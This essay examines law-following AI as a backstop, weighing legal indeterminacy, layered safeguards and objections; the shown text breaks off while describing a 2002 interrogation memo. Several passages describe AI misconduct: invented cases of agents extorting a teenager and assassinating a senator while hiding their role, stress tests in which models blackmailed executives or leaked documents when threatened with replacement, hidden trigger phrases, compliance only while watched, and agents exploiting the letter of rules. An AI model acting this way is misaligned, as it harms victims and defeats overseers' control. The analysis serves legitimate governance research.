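# Law-following as a backstop for AI systems: unsettled law, other safeguards, and the harm that law permits

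## What a legal backstop is and which objection it answers

Law-following AI is an AI system designed to refuse acts that would break a defined set of laws, even when its user orders them. The proposal mainly concerns AI agents, which produce text but also act on a computer, for example by sending messages, moving money or filing documents. Its supporters, mostly legal scholars and AI governance researchers, offer it as a backstop, meaning a safeguard that holds when others have failed, and not as a full account of good behaviour. One objection is that law is often unsettled, and it is hard to see how a machine could be built to obey a rule whose meaning lawyers dispute. One reply is that a backstop can tolerate a good deal of unsettled law, provided that other safeguards are also in place.

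Suppose a town wants a contractor to repair a bridge, and a construction firm tells its AI agent to win the contract. The agent could forge a safety certificate. It could copy a rival's price lists in bulk from the rival's website, in breach of the terms of use. The country's courts disagree on whether such copying counts as unauthorised access to a computer. Or the agent could notice from a public question-and-answer page that the rival has the wrong closing date, and say nothing. The country's law does not require one bidder to correct another.

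The forgery is plainly illegal. Competent lawyers disagree about whether the copying is legal. The silence is lawful, although the rival loses its chance and the town may pay more for its bridge. Conduct that breaks no law but is seriously harmful or wrong is usually called "lawful but awful", and staying silent about a mistaken closing date is a mild example. A law-following agent refuses to forge the certificate, but its legal constraint doesn't stop it from keeping quiet. It is much less clear what the agent should do about the price lists.

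*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Fordham Law Review, 2025) compares the idea with two other aims of AI design: intent alignment, in which a system does what its user or operator intends, and value alignment, in which it acts within moral constraints whatever the user intends. Intent alignment is enough to prevent the forgery if the owner of the construction firm is honest, but if she is willing to break the law to win the contract, an intent-aligned agent forges the certificate for her. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman", meaning that it is loyal and breaks the law whenever that serves the person it works for. A value-aligned agent might refuse the forgery, the copying and the silence, but that depends on its values, which the developer usually chooses.

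The legal floor is the minimum standard of conduct that the chosen laws set. A law-following agent refuses acts below the floor and leaves acts above it to other standards. It is an open question which laws make up the floor. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for obedience to every law, and they care far more about murder than about jaywalking. They think the floor is most likely to include central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). They also think the case for law-following is strongest where agents stand in for government officials. The law does not currently impose duties on AI systems, and many offences require a state of mind, such as an intent to deceive. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore adopt the working assumption that an agent violates the law if a human who did the same thing would probably have violated it.

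The legal constraint is one of several layered safeguards, which are protections used together so that one may catch what another misses. In the bridge case, the developer may also have trained the agent to avoid deceit, a monitoring program may flag a certificate that appeared on the firm's computers an hour before the bid, and an employee may read the bid before it goes out.

### A constraint, as opposed to a goal

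O'Keefe and colleagues describe the law as a "side constraint" on an otherwise loyal agent. The agent can choose from a set of acts A, and L is the subset of acts that break none of the chosen laws. U(a) measures how well an act a serves the user. A law-following agent in this sense picks the act in L with the highest U(a). An agent that treats lawfulness as one of its goals instead picks the act in A with the highest U(a) − c × V(a), where V(a) measures how serious the violation is and c is the weight the designer gives to violations.

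For any fixed weight on breaking the law, a large enough gain will outweigh the violation. If the forged certificate adds 5 million to the firm's expected profit and the weighted violation subtracts 3 million, the agent with the goal forges it. Its designer can raise the weight c, but a contract big enough to outweigh the new penalty will eventually come up. The constrained agent never makes the comparison, because the forgery is not among its options.

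A henchman makes a similar calculation, but weighs expected fines and lost reputation instead of the designer's penalty. To an observer, this can look like respect for the law, but the calculation changes if there is no risk of detection. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a drug smuggler who keeps carefully to the speed limit because being stopped with drugs in the car would be far worse for him than arriving late.

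The constraint removes illegal options but does not rank the legal ones. An honest bid with a courteous note to the rival and an honest bid with no note are both in L, so only U ranks them. Since U measures service to the firm, the agent will leave out the note unless some other standard applies. A legal floor therefore cannot be the whole of an agent's ethics, even if it works perfectly.

The formula also assumes that L has a clear boundary, which it may not have in practice. An agent deciding whether to copy the price lists can at best estimate the probability that copying them is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and are open to letting agents take some legal risk, including by doing things the agents themselves judge may be illegal. That is sensible, since an agent that refused every act with any conceivable legal doubt would be of little use. But somebody then has to decide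 how much legal risk is acceptable, and the laws that make up the floor usually don't set that threshold.

### From programmed rules to legal alignment

The idea that machines should obey rules is as old as AI. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) trace it to the "Three Laws of Robotics" in Isaac Asimov's 1942 fiction and to a 1950 paper in which Alan Turing compared a learning machine to the US Constitution. Legal scholars who later wrote about it mostly pictured programmers translating a few statutes into code, and many doubted that this could work. Mark Chinen, a law professor whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite, wrote in 2016 that "law cannot always be reduced to a set of rules of decision."

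Cullen O'Keefe proposed the present version informally in 2022, in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In the title of his 28 April post, he claimed that intent alignment plus superintelligence produces lawless AI by default. A very capable agent that only serves its user could bribe or intimidate officials, fabricate evidence and hide assets on the user's behalf. The Fordham article, which O'Keefe wrote with Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposed legislation to address this worry. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents and, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, require them to be law-following by design.

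The survey by Kolt and colleagues widened the idea into a field called legal alignment, with three lines of research. The first uses the content of legal rules as a target for AI behaviour, and includes the legal floor. The second borrows methods of legal interpretation to help systems read any written instructions, including a developer's. The third uses legal institutions, such as the law of agency, as models for problems like delegation and trust. The survey also states the modest role most explicitly, describing legal alignment as a "critical lower bound" that complements other methods and is not a catch-all solution. The modesty in the Fordham article was more about which laws an agent should follow and how strictly. O'Keefe is one of the survey's seventeen authors, so its agreement with the article is not independent support.

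Between Chinen's remark and the Fordham article, language models answered much of the old worry about translating law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current systems can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language and search for recent changes, and that future agents could consult a lawyer in hard cases. But the law itself is unsettled in places, so a machine that reads a statute as well as a good lawyer will still reach questions on which good lawyers disagree.

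### Why legal texts leave cases open

Law is indeterminate when the accepted legal materials (statutes, precedents, rules of interpretation) do not fix one right answer to a case. The standard example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), in which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes.

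Hart argued that people could not communicate rules unless general words had some standard instances that nobody doubts. These form a "core of settled meaning". Around it lies what he called a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instance but lack others. Under a rule that forbids vehicles, for example, a toy car falls in the penumbra because it has wheels and a motor but carries nobody. Human invention and natural processes keep producing such variants, so the drafter of a rule cannot deal with all of them in advance, and the person who applies it has to decide. A judge can deduce that the toy car is forbidden if it is a vehicle, but cannot deduce whether it is a vehicle. Lawyers often refer to the core and the penumbra as the settled core and unsettled cases.

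Hart also described what happens when a judge fails to notice that a case is unsettled. The judge takes a car as the model, picks out some of its features (it runs on land, it can carry a person, it propels itself) and treats them as the definition of a vehicle in every context. A ban on vehicles in the park then allows bicycles and aeroplanes but excludes an electric toy car big enough for a child to ride in. The result looks rigorous, but it depends on features that the judge chose and the rule doesn't specify. A law-following AI can likewise give confident, consistent answers in every case even though the law hasn't settled any of the hard ones.

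Some philosophers think that Hart conceded too little. Lon Fuller, his American critic, asked about a truck in perfect working order that stands in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, so on Hart's account it should fall within the core. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller had little objection to Hart's account of the penumbra but rejected the idea that the meaning of words could fix the core. Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covered the truck without asking what the rule was for. If he is right, clear wording is not enough to make a case clear. This matters less for the forged certificate than for the truck, because the wording and purpose of the law against forgery support the same answer. It would matter for an agent that relied on wording alone.

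Karl Llewellyn, a leading American legal realist, went further than either. Rule-scepticism, the view associated with his school, holds that written rules do not by themselves determine how cases are decided. In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision*, Llewellyn (1950) reported that one good state court had used 26 ways of handling its own precedents in a single day's published opinions, often several within one opinion. All 26 were correct by the standards of the profession. For example, a court could follow a precedent because its reason extended to the new facts, or set it aside because the new facts were different. He thought a disputed question of law might have "two, three, or ten" correct answers available.

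He found the same pattern in the canons of construction, the maxims that courts use to interpret statutes. He wrote that there were two opposing canons on almost every point, and he printed them in two columns, as thrust and parry. Four of the pairs run roughly as follows.

| Canon | Opposing canon |
|---|---|
| A statute cannot go beyond its text. | A court may carry a statute beyond its text to achieve its purpose. |
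| Courts will not extend a statute that departs from the common law. | Courts will read such a statute liberally if its nature is remedial. |
| A statute that creates a new penalty or liability does not apply to past acts. | A remedial statute may apply to past acts if that promotes justice. |
| Where the design of a statute is distinctly stated, there is nothing to interpret. | Courts may look for the real purpose behind the ostensible one. |

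The top pair of canons gives each side an argument about the price lists. Suppose the statute bans access to a computer "without authorisation" and the rival's website is open to the public. The construction firm's lawyer argues that a statute cannot go beyond its text, and that nobody needs authorisation to open a public page. The rival's lawyer answers that the statute's purpose was to protect businesses from having their data taken, and that courts may carry a statute beyond its words to achieve its purpose. Both arguments are professionally respectable, so an agent that had learned every canon would still need some reason to prefer one.

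Llewellyn added that the choice among correct answers is frequently almost automatic, and he estimated that this was true of about six in ten appealed cases. But he attributed this regularity to the court's traditions, its judges' temper and their sense of the situation, which can make a result predictable even where the text does not fix it. Hart drew a milder conclusion from the same facts. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he accused the realists of exaggerating. He argued that some applications of a law may be unclear, but it does not follow that most are, and people generally find the law easy enough to follow.

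O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish law that is "hard" to discern from law that is genuinely indeterminate. If the country's highest court settled the copying question last month and the agent has not found the judgment, better research will uncover the answer. If no such judgment exists, and both readings fit everything that courts and legislators have laid down, further research won't help and somebody with authority has to choose. Legal philosophers dispute whether indeterminate cases really occur. A split between courts does not prove that they do, since one of the courts may simply be wrong. An agent with a bid to submit by noon may be unable to tell the two situations apart. Over time, more capable AI should reduce the number of questions that are merely hard, but it has no obvious way of reducing the number that have no answer.

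### The objection and the reply

The objection is that a text that does not fix results cannot specify a system. A specification for a machine has to sort acts into those the machine may perform and those it must refuse, before the machine acts. Legal texts do not do this in unsettled cases, yet the agent will still either copy the price lists or leave them alone. If the text did not determine which, then the agent's training, the developer's preferences or the last argument the agent happened to read did. On this view, calling the outcome "following the law" hides where the decision came from.

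The scope of the objection depends on which account of law one accepts. On Hart's account, it applies only in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a rule applies, and not to clear cases such as the forged certificate. A thorough rule-sceptic would apply it to every case, and say that even the ban on forgery is firm because of the habits of courts, not its wording. This stronger version weakens the engineering case less than it seems to, because an agent that reliably refuses to forge certificates is useful whether the statute or the settled practice of judges makes forgery a clear case.

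The reply examined here accepts most of this but denies that it matters so much. It holds that law would have to determine every result if it were the only safeguard against harmful acts by the agent, but it is one of several. Law can catch the forgery without any theory of interpretation, which makes it worth having even if values training, monitoring and human review must deal with the price lists.

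This reply has some merit, because an incomplete safeguard can still prevent a great deal of harm, and no other safeguard is complete either. But it also changes the law's role. Supporters recommend the legal floor as a backstop for when values training has failed and nobody is watching, whereas the reply relies on other safeguards where the law is unsettled. The law can serve as the backstop for one act, such as the forged certificate, while the other safeguards do so for another, such as the price lists. The problem arises when the law is unsettled and the other safeguards also fail. For example, the agent's training may have left it indifferent to the rival, the monitor may detect only ordinary web traffic, and the employee who reads the bid may not know where the prices came from. The legal constraint is then the only safeguard left, even though it is unsettled whether the law prohibits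 the act.

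## The case for law as one safeguard among several

O'Keefe and colleagues base their case on situations where the danger comes from the person giving the orders. A dishonest owner of the construction firm would also control most of the other safeguards, since she decides who reads the bid and which monitoring programs run on the firm's computers.

### The henchman and two crimes

An AI henchman could be a better accomplice than a person. It has no selfish interests, so the police can't persuade it to testify by offering a lighter sentence. Its user may be able to erase its memory. It lacks the impulsiveness that makes many human offenders a risk to the people they work for, and it might hide its crimes from the user, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for such agents. A legal constraint makes an agent less useful to its user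 whenever breaking the law would benefit the user, and they think many ordinary people wouldn't mind if their agents broke a few minor rules for them.

They illustrate the danger with two invented cases. In the first, set in 2028, a 16-year-old called Kendall posts a screenshot in an online chat group showing that his $1,000 stake in a cryptocurrency is now worth over $100,000. One member of the group is an AI agent working for criminals, who have told it to find people with large recent gains and extort them. The agent buys data from brokers, matches Kendall's pseudonymous email address to his real name and compiles a list of hundreds of his relatives, classmates and other contacts. It then makes fake pornographic images of him and threatens to send them to everyone on the list unless he hands over 90 per cent of his holding within 24 hours, and he pays.

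The article's footnotes list the likely offences as child pornography for the images, extortion for the threat and money laundering for the way the agent passes on the proceeds. They list no offence for buying the boy's data or working out who he is. A law-following agent would refuse the job as the criminals describe it. But if they had asked only for a file on Kendall and had written the threat themselves, none of the listed offences would clearly have stopped the agent from helping.

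The second case is set in 2032. President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens in the polls and would do much better against his running mate. Through an AI adviser, she secretly orders a group of military AI agents, "Cyber SEAL Team Six", to assassinate Stephens. The agents learn that his self-driving campaign bus will cross a bridge in Michigan. They take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board, and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide their involvement.

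In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a president has absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within the office's exclusive constitutional powers. Dissenting justices warned that the ruling could protect a president who gave an order like Palmer's, though other lawyers strongly contest that reading. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the killing is murder whether or not the president is immune, so a human soldier would have a duty to disobey. The agents can therefore know that the act is illegal without settling whether the president can be punished. That question matters a great deal to a henchman, because its main reason to obey the law is to keep its principal out of trouble. Some unsettled law therefore stops mattering once an agent treats the law as a constraint rather than a set of penalties.

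### Why loyalty and liability are not enough

Both crimes are compatible with perfect intent alignment, since the agents do exactly what their principals want. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent may break the law even if its user wants it to obey. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee that an advanced agent will do what its user intends, and existing techniques often fail in current models.

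The proposed remedy could also fail, because developers would have to instil respect for the law with much the same techniques. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) acknowledge this in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, asking how anyone could be sure that an agent obeys the law as carefully when unobserved as when watched, or that no secret phrase switches the constraint off. Their argument gives society a reason to want law-following agents, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a reliable one.

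An alternative is to leave the agent's design alone and make its developer or user pay for the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues support liability and want law-following to complement it. They worry that liability is weakest in government, where various immunities protect the state and its officials. They give the example of a prisoner who will suffer permanent damage to his eyesight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to get the prison pharmacy to withhold the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal statute that allows claims against state officials who violate constitutional rights, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the statute does not apply, because the agent is not a legal person. In a state with strong immunity, the prisoner can't sue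 the state either. The pharmacy staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, so nobody is liable for the injury.

Automation also weakens the informal safeguard of people refusing to cooperate. A would-be dictator needs the help of soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom may refuse, while loyal AI agents in the same jobs would not. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that agents in the US tax service could pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of the decision, which would give a court little to examine. In such cases, requiring agents to follow the law partly makes up for the protections lost when they replace people.

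The law already treats human agents and organisations in a similar way. An employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and a director who deliberately causes a company to break the law breaches a duty to the company. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that lawmakers have never relied only on punishing powerful artificial entities after the fact, but have also tried to build obedience into them. The comparison is fair but limited, because a company obeys the law through people who can go to prison, and an AI agent contains no such people.

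The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law depends on who uses them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan insist on this requirement for agents with the government's most coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, and they suggest that the US Congress could make it a condition of funding. They have no strong view on how to regulate agents that private users control, and they think the police and civil courts can probably provide a significant check on these agents. By that standard, the case for a requirement is much stronger for the president's military agents than for the construction firm's bidding agent.

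### Why law and not the developer's values

A developer could try to prevent the same crimes by training agents to be decent. The main objection to relying on this is political, because value alignment lets developers control how agents respond to other people's lawful requests, using ethical views that few users have any say in. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, whose image generator was meant to produce more diverse pictures. In early 2024 it drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and it refused to depict a white couple while depicting couples of other races. They also cite research that consistently found that AI systems expressed political views closest to those of the centre left.

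Kolt and colleagues give the fuller positive argument. In a democracy, people can write to their legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. The instructions that AI companies write for their models usually go through no comparable process. Law also has procedures for ending disagreements. A high court can decide whether copying the price lists was legal, and its ruling will bind even people who think it mistaken. People may never agree on whether it was wrong for the construction firm's agent to keep quiet about its rival's mistake over the closing date, and no institution can settle that question for them.

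Law is also far more detailed. Kolt and colleagues compare the mass of decided cases behind most legal rules with the few short examples that explain a principle such as "uphold fairness" in a company's instructions. When legislators amend a statute, the standard agents must meet also changes. Developers don't have to decide the new standard, though somebody still has to make sure the agents know about it.

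I find the argument from legitimacy persuasive for laws that a working democracy has made openly, but it doesn't extend to every law.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that law can reflect or amplify inequalities of power, and that some laws mainly harm minorities who can't change them by voting. A procedure for settling disputes also doesn't guarantee an answer when an agent needs one. A court ruling on the price lists in three years' time won't help an agent whose bid is due at noon.

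### How much the defenders claim

None of these authors thinks law should be an agent's only constraint. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think agents will probably need some value alignment too, because the law leaves out much of morality. They call the law a starting point for constraints that go beyond the user's intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues describe law-following design as one way for the law to respond to AI agents, though not necessarily the only way.

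O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want to start by developing a "minimally viable" version of the policy. They suggest choosing a set of laws that protects the US legal order and citizens' most basic interests, since obeying every law would probably be impracticable. In later work, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* introduces law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

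Kolt and colleagues answer the complaint that law is too lenient by treating law as a lower bound, which they consider necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. Law covers only a small part of what a community values, and there are many areas of life that it governs badly or shouldn't govern at all. Other methods can pursue more ambitious aims, such as the user's long-term health and well-being. Kolt and colleagues think a lower bound that permits some bad conduct is still useful, because developers do not currently design AI systems specifically to respect the law, and researchers have already observed a system engaging in insider trading in a test.

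The opposite complaint, that law is too strict, is harder for them to answer. They agree that rigid obedience can be unjust or harmful. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit would be a poor choice for taking a dying passenger to hospital, and people now admire some acts of civil disobedience. They also think a well-aligned system must refuse to obey laws that support genocide or slavery.

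These concessions are hard to reconcile with the word "necessary". If obeying the law is necessary for ethical conduct, no breach of the law can be ethical, yet Kolt and colleagues plainly believe that some breaches are. Part of the conflict disappears because the law itself contains exceptions, such as the defence of necessity, which may excuse the speeding car. The rest disappears only if someone excludes unjust laws from the lower bound. The lower bound is therefore a selection of laws, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, and whoever makes the selection needs a standard other than law.

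### The reply to indeterminacy in four premises

Kolt and colleagues give two answers to the objection that law is unsettled. They point out that every set of rules written in ordinary language has the same problem, including the instructions that developers already give their models. They also argue that legal systems have at least partial remedies: rules about who may make and change rules, precedents that guide later decisions, and canons of interpretation.

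The comparison with developers' instructions shows that law is no less clear than the alternatives, but law could still be too unclear to rely on. Canons of interpretation are the weakest remedy for unclear law because, as Llewellyn found, they tend to come in opposing pairs. Precedent is a better remedy because a decided case can settle a question, but only after someone has brought the case.

The reply that relies on other safeguards is a separate argument. It runs through the defenders' modest claims about law's role, and it can be set out in four premises:

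1. The core of the law is settled enough for an agent to act on.
2. The gravest harms lie mostly in that core.
3. Other safeguards handle the unsettled cases.
4. Those safeguards do not fail in the same cases, either as one another or as the legal constraint.

The conclusion is that a legal constraint can be a useful backstop even though much of the law is unsettled. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to show that the constraint does enough to be useful, and premises 3 and 4 that its gaps are tolerable.

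As an invented example, suppose users order their agents to commit 1,000 gravely harmful acts, of which 900 are plainly illegal and 100 are legally unsettled. The legal constraint stops 95 per cent of the plainly illegal acts and none of the unsettled ones, which leaves 145. Three other safeguards (values training, monitoring and human review) then apply, and each misses one act in five. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same act 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the time, so about one of the 145 acts gets through. The table changes one premise at a time.

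| Assumption | Acts the legal constraint stops | Acts that get past every safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 855 | about 1 |
| Premise 1 fails: the constraint stops only half of the 900 plainly illegal acts | 450 | about 4 |
| Premise 2 fails: only 100 acts are plainly illegal and 900 are unsettled | 95 | about 7 |
| Premise 3 fails: the other safeguards stop no unsettled acts | 855 | about 100 |
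| Premise 4 fails: the other safeguards all miss the same acts | 855 | 29 |

Without premise 1 or premise 2, few acts get through, but more of this is due to the other safeguards. In the premise 2 row, the legal constraint stops fewer than one act in ten, so it is a weak backstop. Without premise 3 or premise 4, the constraint stops as many acts as before, but the gaps in the law become dangerous.

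The defenders come close to asserting premise 1. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to reason about their legal duties "fairly reliably" without constant human help, but that is a prediction about how well agents will read the law, not about how much of it is settled. The word "core" can also cause confusion, because O'Keefe and colleagues use it for the most important laws, such as central parts of constitutional and criminal law, while Hart used it for the cases that a rule plainly covers. An important law can still have a wide penumbra of unclear cases. The prison example avoids this problem because the Supreme Court has clearly established that officials may not deliberately interfere with prescribed treatment, but many constitutional disputes have no such ruling.

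Premise 2 has more explicit support. Kolt and colleagues write that legal alignment would rule out "many of the most harmful behaviors" that malicious users could exploit. They also note that recent California and New York statutes on advanced AI describe some of the risks in terms of murder, assault, extortion and theft, which suggests that legislators are worried about much the same behaviors. But "many" is weaker than "mostly", and Kolt and colleagues warn that some acts are harmless when people do them and harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. Legislators who wrote laws for people had little reason to forbid such acts.

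The defenders assert only part of premise 3. They repeatedly say that law should work alongside other methods, but mostly to address conduct that the law permits, such as the agent's silence about the closing date. A further claim is that the same methods will deal with conduct whose legality is disputed. For such conduct, O'Keefe and colleagues mention consulting human lawyers, but leave the choice of a general rule for uncertain law to future research.

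Values training is poorly suited to guiding an agent where the law is unsettled. If developers' instructions are as open to interpretation as statutes, an agent that turns from an unclear law to an unclear principle of fairness may be no better off. If the developer's values do give a clear answer, the developer is deciding questions that the public has not yet settled in law. The defenders of law-following preferred law because they did not want developers to have that power. This criticism applies less to human review, provided that the reviewer is independent of the user.

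Kolt and colleagues leave Premise 4 implicit. They present the methods as complementary without asking whether they fail together, and the two invented crimes suggest that they sometimes do. The criminals who target Kendall have no reason to review their agent's messages for honesty, and President Palmer will not report her own order. In each case the same bad principal gives the harmful instruction and disables the human check. The legal constraint can still work because extortion and murder are plainly illegal, but it might not if the same principals gave an order of disputed legality.

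Not all doubts about premise 4 count against a legal floor. In the invented figures, if the other safeguards fail independently, the legal constraint prevents only about 7 acts that would otherwise get through, because those safeguards would have caught nearly all of the rest. If they all miss the same acts, it prevents 171. But the number of legally unsettled acts that get through also rises, from about 1 to 20, even if the shared misses are spread evenly. If the misses are concentrated where the law is unsettled, all 100 could get through. That might happen with the price lists, because a monitoring program would classify copying a public web page as ordinary traffic, and the employee who reads the bid would take it for ordinary research.

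## The objection that a minimum must have definite content

A sceptic can accept every figure in that example and still object to the word "minimum". A law that set the minimum wage at "a fair amount" would set no minimum, because employers and workers would disagree about which wages met it. The sceptic thinks that requiring AI systems to follow the law has the same defect wherever the law is unsettled. The three reasons concern how constraints work, when a backstop matters, and how people with a motive treat unclear rules.

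### Acts that the law does not sort

A constraint changes an agent's conduct only by ruling out options. The law rules out the forged certificate but doesn't clearly rule out copying the price lists, so the agent will decide whether to copy them as it would have without the constraint.

The defenders accept that somebody has to interpret the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who writes that applying a written law always requires interpreting it, so human decision-makers would have to stay involved. O'Keefe and colleagues claim only that people can judge legal arguments more easily, and with less controversy, than ethical ones. They add in the 2026 workshop proceedings that legal prohibitions, even badly drafted ones, tend to be much clearer than moral injunctions. Both claims are probably true, but neither resolves the question about the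 price lists.

A better reply is that a partly determinate law still removes options. Suppose that forging the certificate would add 5 million to the construction firm's expected profit, copying the price lists 4 million, and an honest bid 1 million. An unconstrained agent forges the certificate, while an agent bound by a law that is clear only about forgery copies the price lists. The rival still suffers, but ruling out forgery was worthwhile because it kept people from driving over a bridge built by a firm with a fake safety certificate.

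The same numbers show a weakness in this reply. The agent picks the remaining option that serves its user best, rather than one at random, and that option will often be similar to the forbidden act. Tax authorities see this when they close one scheme and taxpayers move to a similar one. Unsettled cases may therefore make up a larger share of what a constrained agent does than of the law as a whole.

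Still, a rule that settles nine cases in ten has definite content in those nine. The sceptic has shown only that the minimum leaves some cases unsettled, which its defenders already admit.

### Relying on a safeguard that has already failed

The usual answer to an incomplete rule is that good values will settle the cases it leaves open. A decent employee who learned that the law on copying a rival's price lists was unclear would ask whether copying them was fair to the rival, and a well-trained agent might do the same.

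The sceptic replies that a backstop matters only when the other safeguards have failed, so it cannot rely on the agent's good values to fill the gaps in the law. An agent with sound values doesn't need the law to stop it from forging a certificate, and nobody should trust an agent with unsound values to handle the price lists. Good values can therefore fill the gaps only when the backstop is hardly needed, and a backstop that depends on them fails when they do.

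The defenders of law-following AI make this objection harder to answer. O'Keefe and colleagues say one advantage of their proposal is that developers and users could create agents with a greater variety of values, because the legal constraint would solve most of the problems that value alignment is meant to solve. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues describe law-following AI as an alternative to value alignment, and therefore a complement to intent alignment. They still leave room for agents to reason morally, but a developer who worries less about an agent's values because the law will constrain it can't then count on those values where the law provides no clear answer.

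One reply to the sceptic is that there are several other safeguards, and they may not all fail at once. An agent with bad values may work for a firm where an alert employee reads every bid and asks where the prices came from. Human review would then cover the gap in the law even though values training had failed. How often safeguards fail together is partly an empirical question. But this reply is weakest against the bad principals who motivate the proposal, because they can control the other safeguards too. President Palmer, for example, chooses who reviews her agents' work.

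The other way is to give the backstop its own rule for doubtful cases, so that it doesn't need help from outside. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an example from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. *AI 2027* suggests that military AI systems could stay out of a genuinely ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. An agent needs no particular moral outlook to follow such a rule, only the ability to recognise that the law is unclear.

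Refusing every act of doubtful legality would answer the sceptic in principle, but an agent that did so would be of little use. The rule also assumes that the agent will notice the doubt, and an agent with a strong reason to do something may wrongly conclude that the law clearly permits it.

### The letter and the spirit

Lawyers do this for clients all the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the AI henchman to the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897. The bad man wants to know the law only to predict what will happen to him, so he treats a loophole as an opportunity. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to behave instead like someone who takes what Hart called the internal point of view, accepting the rules as a guide to conduct whether or not he thinks them morally right. But even a law-following agent is loyal to its user, so it always has a reason to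 prefer whichever reading of the law lets it finish the task.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), an independent researcher, turns this into a dilemma in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. She does not oppose the proposal. She thinks the law could easily impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, because Spanish and British law already treat some investment funds roughly this way. Her doubts are about what it would mean to align an agent with the law.

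If developers train the agent to satisfy the letter of the law, the wording becomes a target, and Hernandez Delgado expects the result known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A capable agent will look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", an act that satisfies the wording but defeats its purpose. If developers instead train the agent to follow the spirit of the law, it must work out the purpose behind each rule and act on it, which, she argues, "collapses back into value alignment". An agent that can tell letter from spirit already relies on moral or social reasoning, which brings back the disputes that law was supposed to avoid.

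The price lists illustrate both halves. If the rival's terms of use forbid automated copying, the agent could hire fifty people online to copy the lists by hand. This satisfies the letter of the ban, but whether it violates the spirit depends on what the ban is for. Copying by hand is harmless if the rival wanted to stop programs from overloading its website, but as bad as automated copying if it wanted to keep its prices from competitors.

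Hernandez Delgado is right about the letter of the law, but her claim about its spirit is too general. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law-following agent must at least do "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand what the law requires. The agent has to find out what other people were trying to protect, but it doesn't have to share their concern, just as a historian can explain the purpose of a medieval guild rule without wanting to revive the guild. A statute's preamble, its drafting history and the decided cases often point to one purpose, and an agent that acts on that purpose isn't applying the developer's morality.

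Where those materials support two purposes, describing them can't settle which one to follow, so somebody must choose. The defenders have not settled how to make that choice. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agent should be a textualist, who goes by the words, or a purposivist, who goes by the aim, and they accept that developers will have to make explicit decisions about interpretation and values. So her dilemma holds for rules whose purpose is disputed, which make up a large part of the unsettled law.

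She also doubts whether any constraint will hold, however clear it is. She cites stress tests by Anthropic, an AI developer, in which Lynch and colleagues put 16 leading models to work in simulated companies and then threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. In at least some runs, models from every major developer did something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents. Plain instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

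These results count against law-following AI, but they don't support the objection about definite content. "Do not disclose confidential data" is about as definite as a rule can be, and some models broke it. Hernandez Delgado reports more favourable results from a test in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the laws of war, such as targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the time. But the requests were blatant, and she warns that models may not keep refusing in long conversations, when requests are disguised, or when they work with little supervision.

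Her main worry, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan share, is "performative compliance", or obedience that lasts only while someone is watching. She proposes a benchmark that tests whether compliance lasts under pressure, along with monitoring after release. Both would help with clearly illegal conduct, but less with the price lists, because a benchmark needs known correct answers and the law on the price lists is unsettled.

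### How a legality check gave way in 2002

A strong motive can affect how government lawyers interpret an unclear word. In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh interrogation methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed was a senior member of al-Qaeda. Federal law makes torture a crime and defines it as conduct "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". The CIA asked the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the executive branch, whether its plan was legal. The office's answer was the main legal check on the interrogators, because its interpretations generally bind the executive branch and, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, many of the rules it interprets are unlikely ever to come before a court.

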